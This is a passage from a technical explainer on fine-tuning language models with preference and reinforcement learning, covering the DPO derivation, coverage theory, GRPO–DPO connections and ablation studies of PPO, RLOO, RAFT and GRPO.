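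The ranking does change the average direction. If a response outscores a fraction $F$ of what the policy would write, it is the best of $K$ samples with probability $F^{K-1}$ (ignoring ties), so RAFT behaves like REINFORCE with $F^{K-1}$ as the reward. With $K=4$, a response better than 90% of the others gets a reward of 0.73, and a median response gets 0.125.

Dong and colleagues see an advantage in using rankings, which ignore the scale of the reward. But the winner of a near-tie then gets as much weight as a clear winner, much as in GRPO. If all $K$ attempts at a math problem are wrong, RAFT still trains the model to imitate one of them, unless the programmer discards such groups.

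Without the KL option, the method also has no built-in stopping point before all probability is on the single highest-scoring response. If each stage copied the best-of-4 choice perfectly, two stages would be equivalent to picking the best of 16 responses from the original model, and five stages to picking the best of 1,024.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the closed-form best policy $\pi^*$ given earlier. To see why it is the best, note that the KL-penalized objective for one prompt equals

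$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The infeasible sum $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between two rewards. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, and writing $h(y)$ for its log ratio to the reference model on response $y$, gives the DPO loss for a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$:

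$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)$$

The DPO loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with β times the log ratio as the score. Rafailov and colleagues call this score an implicit reward. Training needs the policy, the frozen reference model and the labeled pairs, but the policy doesn't have to generate any responses.

Suppose β is 0.1, the DPO paper's default, and training has made the preferred sleep answer 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model and the rejected one a twentieth as likely. The log ratios are then +2 and −3, so the margin $m$ is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The loss is 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log ratios were zero.

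The gradient shows what each pair contributes:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on the update. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the preferred response's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's without this weight. On summaries, the resulting model repeated a single word over and over.

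### Why both responses can become less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the log ratios. If they are −5 and −10 instead of +2 and −3, the margin is still 0.5 and the loss is still 0.47, but the preferred response is about 150 times less likely than under the reference model, and the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier papers in which both responses became less likely during real DPO training. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever probability the two responses lose goes to other responses.

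Some decline is unavoidable if the responses in the dataset are samples from the reference model. Their log ratios then average $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive, so any change to the policy lowers the average log-probability of preferred and rejected responses taken together. The average for preferred responses alone must also fall if the reference model matches their distribution. One earlier explanation relies on this assumption, but Song and colleagues find it unrealistic because the reference model usually generates both responses in a pair.

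They also show that the decline can be harmless. Take three answers to the sleep question that the reference model finds equally likely: a single line, a paragraph and a full plan, with true rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. The dataset compares only the line with the paragraph. If the policy represents answers by how detailed they are, learning that the paragraph beats the line also raises the plan. At β = 1 the best policy writes the plan 99% of the time, so both answers in the dataset become much rarer. (This adapts an example that Song and colleagues print with the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the unseen answer the worst.)

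In their simulation, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the preference pairs covered only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the log-probability of preferred responses while raising that of the best response, which was not in any pair. So a falling likelihood of preferred responses is not unique to DPO. Whether it is harmful depends on which responses gain the probability, and a fixed dataset has no labels for those responses.

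### Iterative and online DPO

Iterative DPO supplies such labels. The current policy writes new responses, a reward model or checker turns them into preference pairs, DPO trains on those pairs, and the cycle repeats. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) sample 25 responses per prompt and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest. Online DPO uses the freshest data, with new pairs for each batch, although Swamy and colleagues use the name even for a single round. Both variants reintroduce generation and a judge, but not the critic.

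Iterative DPO also requires a choice of reference model after the first round. Swamy and colleagues reset it to whichever policy generated the data. If every round reached its exact optimum for the same rewards, $n$ rounds with resets would end at the same policy as one round with β divided by $n$. For example, ten rounds at β = 0.1 would match one round at β = 0.01. A comparison of iterative and ordinary DPO at the same β can therefore reflect a difference in the effective strength of the KL penalty as well as in the data.

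### When DPO and reinforcement learning share an optimum

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, is the implicit reward of exactly one policy. The proof requires the reference model to give every response a positive probability. DPO then has the same best policy as reinforcement learning with the true reward if four more things hold:

- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.
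- The comparisons cover all responses and are unlimited in number.
- The network can represent the best policy.
- Training reaches the minimum of the loss.

Language models meet the requirement of positive probability because the softmax function that produces token probabilities never outputs zero. Real datasets, however, fall far short of the conditions on data. If people would choose one answer over another 90% of the time, the loss for that pair is lowest at a margin of 2.2. But most datasets have only one label per pair, which has the same effect on the loss as a 100% preference. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and β no longer determines how far the policy should move. In practice, early stopping and the limits of the network determine that.

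Human preferences need not follow Bradley-Terry either. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 90% of the time. No set of scores can express this cycle. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO optimum is still unique when the data and the reference model both give every response positive probability, but in general it has no closed form. The optimum also depends on which pairs people compare. If all three answers are equally common in the data, the preferences cancel out and DPO leaves the reference model unchanged. If C is rare, DPO greatly raises the probability of A relative to B. A separate reward model fitted to the same pairs would have the same distortion, so the distortion is not a reason to prefer PPO.

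Swamy and colleagues prove a version of the equivalence that needs no coverage. On any finite dataset, DPO and reward-model reinforcement learning have the same optimum if the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy and both stages reach their exact optimum. In two other results, reinforcement learning is safer where data are missing. The conclusions differ because the proofs allow different reward functions.

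### A counterexample with three responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that every policy PPO can reach by perfectly optimizing a fitted reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, while some policies that minimize the DPO loss are out of PPO's reach. The first half follows from the derivation above, since the best policy for a reward model has that same reward model as its implicit reward. For the second half they give an example with one prompt, three responses and a single label, which prefers the first response to the second:

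| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the first two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is zero, regardless of the third response's probability. PPO can't give the third response any probability, because its optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response, which is zero for the third.

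The example depends on the reference model giving the third response zero probability. Suppose it instead gives the three responses 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The single label doesn't involve the third response, so a reward model can fit the label perfectly and still score the third response 0.61 points above the first. At β = 0.1, the best policy for that reward model puts 90% on the third response, as the bad DPO solution does. Once every probability is positive, each DPO solution is the best policy for some reward model that fits the labels equally well. The two sets of solutions are then the same, so the strict gap in the theorem disappears. Making the third response rarer adds little protection. Even if its reference probability is one in a million, a reward error of 1.5 points is enough for the best policy to choose it most of the time.

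The two methods still differ in how they treat the third response. PPO occasionally samples it, scores it and applies the KL penalty to it. If the reward model gives it the same score as the first response, its probability settles at about 2%. The DPO loss has no term for the third response, but that alone doesn't lead DPO to the bad solution. If each response had its own weight, plain gradient descent would raise the first response's weight and lower the second's until the third had almost no probability left.

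A neural network shares weights between responses, so training on one pair can raise or lower the probability of a third response. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. With DPO, the probability of one response that wasn't in the data rose from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

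Song and colleagues found that DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses even in a simulation where 500 responses shared no features. Plain gradient descent from a uniform start would have lowered it, so the result seems to depend on details of the policy or the optimizer as well. So Xu and colleagues' warning is sound as a claim about how networks generalize, but their theorem does not prove it for real language models.

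### How much of the response space the data cover

Song and colleagues object that Xu and colleagues' example relies on arbitrarily large reward errors and on labels that never vary. They look for a separation that holds even when the true rewards are bounded and both methods have learned them accurately, on average, for responses that the reference model produces. The key quantity is coverage, the largest factor by which a policy can exceed the reference model on any response:

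$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

Global coverage requires this bound for every policy, while local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Without global coverage, a DPO policy can provably have tiny errors on the data and still score minus infinity on the objective. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two equally good responses and never writes a third. This model is already optimal. If DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on each of the two responses, then at β = 0.1 each loses 9.5% of its probability, and the third response gains what they lose. Because the reference model gives the third response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite, which makes the objective minus infinity.

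Reinforcement learning avoids this if the learned rewards are bounded. With all scores between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL divergence of its best policy is at most $2R'/\beta$, so local coverage is enough. If ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses, the shortfall from the best possible objective is at most of order

$$C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

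The second bound is never worse than the first, because the nearby policies are a subset of all policies.

The infinite loss, like Xu and colleagues' gap, occurs only if a reference probability is exactly zero. If the third response has a probability of one in a million, the same errors produce a KL divergence of about 1, a penalty equal to 0.1 points of reward. The policy also generates a response of unknown quality nearly a tenth of the time, which may matter more.

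Global coverage holds for any softmax model, but the constant is too large for the guarantee to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so $C_{\text{global}}$ is at least that large. The guarantee for reinforcement learning can be loose too. With scores between −2 and 2 and β at 0.1, the best policy may make a response up to $e^{40}$ (about $2\times10^{17}$) times as likely as it was before training.

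The theorem therefore shows which of two guarantees is stronger, but it does not predict how much actual training runs will differ. Its main assumption, bounded rewards, is reasonable because developers commonly clip or normalize scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning fails on the same example when rewards are unbounded. The theorem also assumes that PPO finds the best policy for its reward model, which is less likely to hold in practice because nothing guarantees it.

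The theory also suggests fixing DPO by adding a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabeled responses. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) does this while keeping DPO's loss on the fixed pairs. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, HyPO cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. That was still below PPO's win rate in earlier work with a similar setup, so poor control of the KL divergence probably explains only part of DPO's disadvantage.

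### When judging is easier than writing

In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, online DPO, which uses a separate reward model to score new responses, beat offline DPO, although both used the same human labels, starting model and loss. They ask why the reward model should help, since it learns from the same preference pairs as DPO and its scores contain no new human judgments. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, passing the labels through a reward model can lose information but never add any.

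Their explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one, just as checking a finished Sudoku takes far less skill than solving it. Simple rules take fewer examples to learn. In the two-stage procedure, the reward model first learns a fairly simple rule that fits the pairs, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy under that rule. DPO searches among all policies, including many that would be best only under a very complicated rule.

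If the second stage loses nothing, the two-stage procedure provably gives the same result as offline training restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. No one has a practical way to impose that restriction directly.

This seems to conflict with the equivalence between policies and reward functions, because if each policy corresponds to one reward, both should be equally hard to learn. Swamy and colleagues answer that converting between them is easy in only one direction. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and each token's term has to account for everything that might follow it, so learning those terms amounts to learning to write. A standard reward model assigns one score to the finished text. On held-out pairs, such reward models were more accurate than models that summed token scores, and DPO's implicit reward was the least accurate.

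Two further findings support the idea that judging summaries is the easier task. A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of the policy's own size. And the online advantage nearly vanished on two tasks designed to make judging as hard as writing:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, generation is no longer harder than judgment. A round of online DPO added about one percentage point to the win rate.
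- **ROUGE-L as the reward.** This metric measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A judge would have to know that person's summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it out. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a further pass of offline DPO did slightly, so the score had not reached its ceiling.

The first test also fits the coverage theory, because there are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so a dataset can cover a larger share of them. The ROUGE-L test separates the explanations better because its summaries have normal length. Even there, a simpler explanation is that the reward model predicted the metric poorly, and online training with a poor reward model doesn't help.

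Another prediction, that the advantage should shrink to zero as the number of labels grows, remains unconfirmed. The advantage stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points across all the dataset sizes tested, and the researchers take this to mean that even the full dataset is much too small. All of these experiments used Pythia models and summaries of Reddit posts.

The equivalence theorem doesn't hold in practice because training doesn't find the exact optimum in either stage, and because a network that scores whole texts learns different functions from one that adds up token scores. With verifiable rewards, the puzzle doesn't arise, because each check of a new answer adds correct information that the original dataset didn't contain.

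### GRPO with two responses

GRPO looks far removed from DPO, but with right-or-wrong rewards it also learns from contrasts. Let $p$ be the share of correct responses in a group. GRPO's advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for each correct response and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for each wrong one. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and length normalization, the average update for the group is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\Big(\overline{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{correct}})} - \overline{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{wrong}})}\Big)$$

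where the bars are averages over the correct and the wrong responses. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that this contrast, more than an accurate baseline, is what makes GRPO work. Correct and wrong responses to the same prompt come from the same model and have similar gradients, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the noise.

When GRPO samples two responses, one correct and one wrong, its update is half the difference between their gradients. DPO's update for the same pair is that difference multiplied by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. If online DPO reset its reference model to the current model before every update, the margin would be zero and this factor would be $\beta/2$. Its step would then be the same as GRPO's, apart from a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb.

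With a fixed reference model, DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, while GRPO gives full weight to any pair with one right and one wrong response, whatever the margin. Without a KL penalty, GRPO's objective is highest when the model never produces wrong answers.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) extends the algebra to any group size, proving that with binary rewards and no clipping, the GRPO and DPO gradients combine the same kind of pairwise differences with different positive weights. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar contrast with clipping included. Neither result shows that the methods are equivalent in the usual sense, because different weights can change the gradient's direction and lead to different policies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) overstates the connection when it writes the two-response GRPO loss as approximately DPO's log-sigmoid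 loss. Wu and colleagues prove only that the gradients share a form, and GRPO's constant weight corresponds to a linear loss.

Their experiments do show that large groups of responses matter less than many developers assumed. Across several models and five math benchmarks, GRPO with two responses per prompt kept 98.1% of the average performance of GRPO with 16, using an eighth of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. Some losses were larger than this average. With two responses, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the 16-response version on MATH-500 but scored 64.8% instead of 69.7% on AMC 2023 competition problems.

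With the same number of rollouts, small groups are about as likely as large ones to produce a usable contrast on a hard question. If the policy solves a question 1% of the time, only 2% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, but eight pairs use as many rollouts as one group of 16, and both have about a 15% chance of producing a contrast. A rare success counts for less in a pair, where GRPO gives a lone correct answer an advantage of 1, compared with 3.9 in a group of 16. Wu and colleagues show that, averaged over many pairs, the advantage is the reward minus the policy's success rate. Two-response GRPO therefore removes, on average, the division by the standard deviation that Dr. GRPO drops on purpose.

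The analysis assumes binary rewards, but a reward model's scores are not binary. With two responses, GRPO's formula gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however small the gap, so the reward model only provides preference labels.

On this view, much of the difference between GRPO and DPO is in which model generated the responses and when. Even that distinction may be less sharp than the usual derivations suggest. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derive the group-based update without assuming that the current policy generated the responses. This gives a reason to expect the update to tolerate older responses, but experiments are needed to measure how much newer ones help.

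## Experiments that remove parts of PPO and GRPO

Ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, give conflicting evidence on whether PPO and GRPO need clipping and whether a model should train on its wrong answers. The results depend heavily on the model and on how researchers use each batch of responses.

### Why a pretrained model might not need PPO's safeguards

Ahmadian and colleagues made the original case for simpler methods. Earlier experiments had found REINFORCE too noisy for text, where each step has tens of thousands of possible tokens, but they started from random or weak models. In a Llama model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, a single token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000 had more than 90%. Ahmadian and colleagues infer that the gradient is not very noisy to begin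 with, so PPO's noise reduction isn't worth the bias it adds.

The measurement supports this inference but does not prove it, because probabilities multiply across tokens. If each token in a 50-token response has a probability of 60%, the whole response has a probability of about one in a hundred billion. Two responses to the same prompt can therefore still differ a lot, and so can their rewards.

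Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on two datasets, TL;DR (Reddit posts with summaries) and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues. They trained Llama-7B on HH only. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses to 1,000 test prompts with the reference summaries for TL;DR or the labelers' preferred replies for HH.

The first experiment varied λ, the setting that controls how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions. On HH with Llama, the reward fell with each reduction in λ, from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The runs with low λ depended almost entirely on one particular critic, and a more accurate critic might have lowered the reward less. Several teams tried to build one in 2025 and 2026.

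Clipping seemed to have almost no effect. It affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and turning it off for both the policy and the critic did no harm. Removing the probability ratio as well slightly improved the reward. These runs made only two updates per batch, so the policy had little chance to move away from the version that generated the responses.

### Win rates and response lengths

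With λ at 1 and without the ratio or clipping, PPO becomes REINFORCE with a critic as its baseline. The table includes this version, along with the average length of the Llama model's replies on HH:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia (%) | HH, Pythia (%) | HH, Llama (%) | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
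| RAFT, four responses | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| RAFT, two responses | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 52.8 |
| REINFORCE, moving average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| REINFORCE, critic as baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

Plain REINFORCE beat PPO in all three settings, by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points. REINFORCE with a critic as its baseline also beat PPO, by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points, so having a critic does not explain most of PPO's deficit. Removing clipping made little difference, so the likelier cause is bootstrapping from the critic's predictions.

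RLOO's lead over PPO is harder to interpret, because RLOO also generates several responses per prompt and so learns from more text per step. Some of the gaps may also be noise. With 1,000 prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points for each win rate, so the 3.1-point gap on TL;DR is weak evidence. On HH with Pythia, RLOO did 3.9 points better with two responses per prompt than with four, although four should give a better baseline.

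PPO's 32.0% on HH with Llama looks like a failed run. Its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, which is too short to offer much help, and GPT-4 was told to pick the more helpful reply. Among the seven online methods, ranking by length gives almost the same order as ranking by win rate, with only RLOO and RAFT with four responses swapping places. Length doesn't explain everything, since DPO wrote by far the longest replies and came fourth. PPO was also tuned over two learning rates, compared with three for RLOO and RAFT.

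### PPO on the same summaries

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes a PPO setup that worked well on TL;DR, designed to reproduce OpenAI's original summarization results in open code. The experiments used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds per size and the same learning rate for every stage of training. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. PPO also beat the supervised model among summaries of similar length.

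This result is close to RLOO's 77.9% and well above the 67.6% that Ahmadian and colleagues got from PPO with the same base model. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the judges differed and this run trained on a million responses rather than about 300,000. But this version of PPO kept the parts that Ahmadian and colleagues consider unnecessary, including bootstrapping at λ = 0.95, clipping and four passes over each batch.

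The study lists more than 20 implementation details, many of which have little to do with PPO's formulas:

- The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, which improves the first updates to the policy.
- A summary without an end-of-text marker gets a fixed score of −1, because the reward model learned to score text only at that marker.
- The marker for the end of the text differs from the one that pads short texts to equal length. If they are the same, supervised training skips both and the model doesn't learn to stop.
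- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, stays off. Otherwise PPO's probability ratios differ from 1 before the policy has changed at all.

PPO can optionally rescale the rewards in each batch to a standard spread, which is known as reward whitening. Whitening made the summaries shorter and lowered the win rate, although the difference in win rate largely disappeared among summaries of similar length. A similar optional setting could therefore have contributed to the 16.5-token replies on HH.

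Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs failed in a different way. They reached a higher KL-penalized reward than the others, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policy had started running words together without spaces. PPO had optimized its objective successfully, but the objective was poor, since the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger ones. A simpler algorithm that optimized the same reward equally well could have failed the same way.

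Together, the two studies make it hard to conclude that PPO gives worse results than REINFORCE or RLOO when it is working properly. Xu and colleagues also found that PPO improved a great deal with tuning. There is stronger evidence that RLOO uses less memory and runs faster. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), which introduced an RLOO program for the company's widely used training library, reports that RLOO roughly matched PPO's win rate while using 50 to 70% less GPU memory. RLOO ran twice as fast as PPO with a 1-billion-parameter model and up to three times as fast with a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

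### Rejection sampling against RLOO and GRPO

RAFT is simpler still, but in Ahmadian and colleagues' tests it used its samples less efficiently than RLOO. Averaged over the three settings, RLOO with two responses per prompt won 61.3% of comparisons, while RAFT with four won 59.5%.

RAFT was also more sensitive to mistakes in the ranking. When Ahmadian and colleagues added large random errors to the reward model's scores, RAFT's reward dropped much further than RLOO's. With a stronger KL penalty, which can also change which response ranks first, RAFT ended up with a lower reward than RLOO and further from the reference model. RAFT gives full weight to whichever response ranks first, whereas RLOO gives it only a small advantage when the scores are close.

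An automatic check of a math answer is far less noisy than a reward model, so RAFT should do better there. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared it with GRPO and PPO on math problems, tuning each method separately and generating four responses per prompt. The scores are average accuracies over three benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
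|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ (RAFT with PPO's ratio and clipping) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej (REINFORCE on mixed groups only) | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models without training on wrong answers. It learned faster for roughly the first 100 iterations, but then its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible tokens. As entropy fell, RAFT++'s attempts at a problem became more alike and it found fewer new solutions. On the Llama model, raising the upper clipping bound to 1.28 kept entropy higher and improved the later results. Training on wrong answers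 therefore helps partly by keeping attempts varied, and other adjustments can provide some of that variety.

### Taking GRPO apart

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed parts of GRPO one at a time. They trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, with eight responses per problem. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format earned 0.1. These are the accuracies on GSM8K's test problems:

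| Training | Qwen 0.5B (%) | Qwen 1.5B (%) | Llama 1B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 61.1 | 37.9 |
| GRPO | 50.9 | 71.0 | 43.0 |
| GRPO without ratio and clipping | 53.1 | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| GRPO with positive advantages only | 35.6 | 70.6 | 41.3 |
| RAFT | 14.1 | 67.0 | 41.8 |
| REINFORCE on raw rewards | 44.7 | 63.6 | 41.1 |

Across nine benchmarks and three models, GRPO without the ratio and clipping beat full GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons, lost nine and tied one. Carrino and colleagues conclude that clipping is unnecessary and that GRPO may do better without it. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak, because 26 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about one time in six. Their listed GRPO settings also omit the number of updates per batch. If there was only one, clipping never took effect, and any difference between the two versions would be due to chance.

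The results for negative feedback are clearer, but only for the smallest model. Without negative advantages, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's reward and response length collapsed within 20 steps, and it ended up less accurate than before training. RAFT did even worse. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing negative advantages lowered the GSM8K score by only 0.4 points.

The format reward may have contributed to the collapse. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong and four of them follow the format. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives each of those four an advantage of 1, the same as a correct answer gets when half the group is correct. RAFT also trains the model to imitate a well-formatted wrong answer. Full GRPO can still penalize such answers on other problems, where correct answers score higher, but training on positive advantages alone cannot.

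REINFORCE on raw rewards has a related weakness. No reward here is below zero, so no update directly lowers the probability of a sampled response. Carrino and colleagues interpret this run as evidence for advantage estimation, but it also shows the effect of removing negative feedback, since subtracting the group mean makes some advantages negative.

### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tried the opposite and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its mistakes. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The results on the MATH test set were:

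| Training | 1 attempt (%) | 8 attempts (%) | 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 |

Training only on wrong answers brought first-attempt accuracy within a point of PPO and GRPO. It also preserved the untrained model's ability to find a solution given many attempts, while training only on correct answers damaged that ability.

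Zhu and colleagues explain this by showing how one update changes the scores that the model converts into token probabilities. Suppose the next token is "6" with probability 0.5, "7" with 0.3 and "2" with 0.2. If the policy samples "6" and the answer is wrong, the update lowers the score for "6" by 0.5 units and raises the others by 0.3 and 0.2. The probability that "6" loses therefore goes mostly to the alternative that was already more likely. If the policy instead samples "7" and the answer is right, the update raises the score for "7" by 0.7 and lowers both others, even if one of them also leads to a correct solution. Repeated updates of this kind concentrate the policy on the first correct solutions it sampled.

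The explanation also implies a limit, since pushing probability toward the model's other guesses helps only if those guesses are good. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the test on three models and got three different results:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either kind of answer alone, though less than with both. Training on wrong answers only matched the full method at 32 attempts.
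- A Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got worse with either kind alone.
- Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on correct answers only, began to guess without working through the problem. Trained on wrong answers only, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text.

Zhu and colleagues' result therefore seems to depend on a model that is already strong in math. Even so, both groups got their best results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training on both correct and wrong answers and giving the wrong ones more weight. Tang and colleagues did best when correct answers had half the weight of wrong ones, compared with one tenth for Zhu and colleagues.

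GRPO penalizes every token of a response whose final answer is wrong, so it also discourages steps that the correct solutions need. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) measured how much GRPO training raised the probability of correct responses. The increases were smallest on questions where the wrong responses contained many correct steps.

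### Groups in which every answer is wrong

Xiong and colleagues gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of −1. Without a baseline, a prompt whose four responses are all wrong produces only penalties. On the Llama model, removing these prompts improved REINFORCE more than any other single change. Removing prompts whose four responses were all correct helped little on its own, but removing both kinds kept entropy steadier. Once both kinds were removed, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added almost nothing.

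GRPO ignores both kinds of prompt automatically. Xiong and colleagues conclude that this filtering is GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE, but one of their tests is hard to reconcile with that. Subtracting the group mean from REINFORCE's rewards filters out the same prompts, yet this version gained no reward and moved further from the reference model. It is also nearly the same algorithm as GRPO. With one correct response in four, it gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, compared with GRPO's 1.73 and −0.58. With two correct, both methods give 1 and −1. Filtering clearly helped plain REINFORCE, but something else in the setup, or chance, must explain why two such similar methods performed so differently.

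All-wrong groups were probably rarer in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which may explain why training on them did not harm their method. Before training, their model failed all eight attempts on only about 12% of MATH test problems. Xiong and colleagues' Llama model started with 13% accuracy on the benchmarks. If its training problems were about as hard, more than half of its groups of four answers would have contained no correct answer.

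Discarding these groups also wastes information if some wrong solutions are better than others. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the responses in an all-wrong group different rewards according to their reasoning steps. This raised average performance, though the gains varied between benchmarks. The gains were largest in early and middle training, when all-wrong groups are common. The method also needs a judge that can assess individual steps, which makes it more complex than checking only the final answer.

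### When clipping starts to matter

Xiong and colleagues also tested RAFT with PPO's probability ratio but no clipping. This version did worse than RAFT with neither the ratio nor clipping. They note that this contradicts Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that clipping is unnecessary, and suggest that clipping rarely takes effect but prevents large errors when it does.

The formula supports this. The gradient of $\rho_t A_t$ is $\rho_t A_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so once a token with a positive advantage has become twice as likely, the next update from the same batch pushes it up twice as hard. For a token with a negative advantage, the ratio shrinks as the token becomes less likely, which weakens each further push. Clipping stops the growth for positive tokens, and plain RAFT avoids it by having no ratio. Because RAFT trains only on positive examples, adding the ratio without clipping leaves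 it especially exposed to these growing updates.

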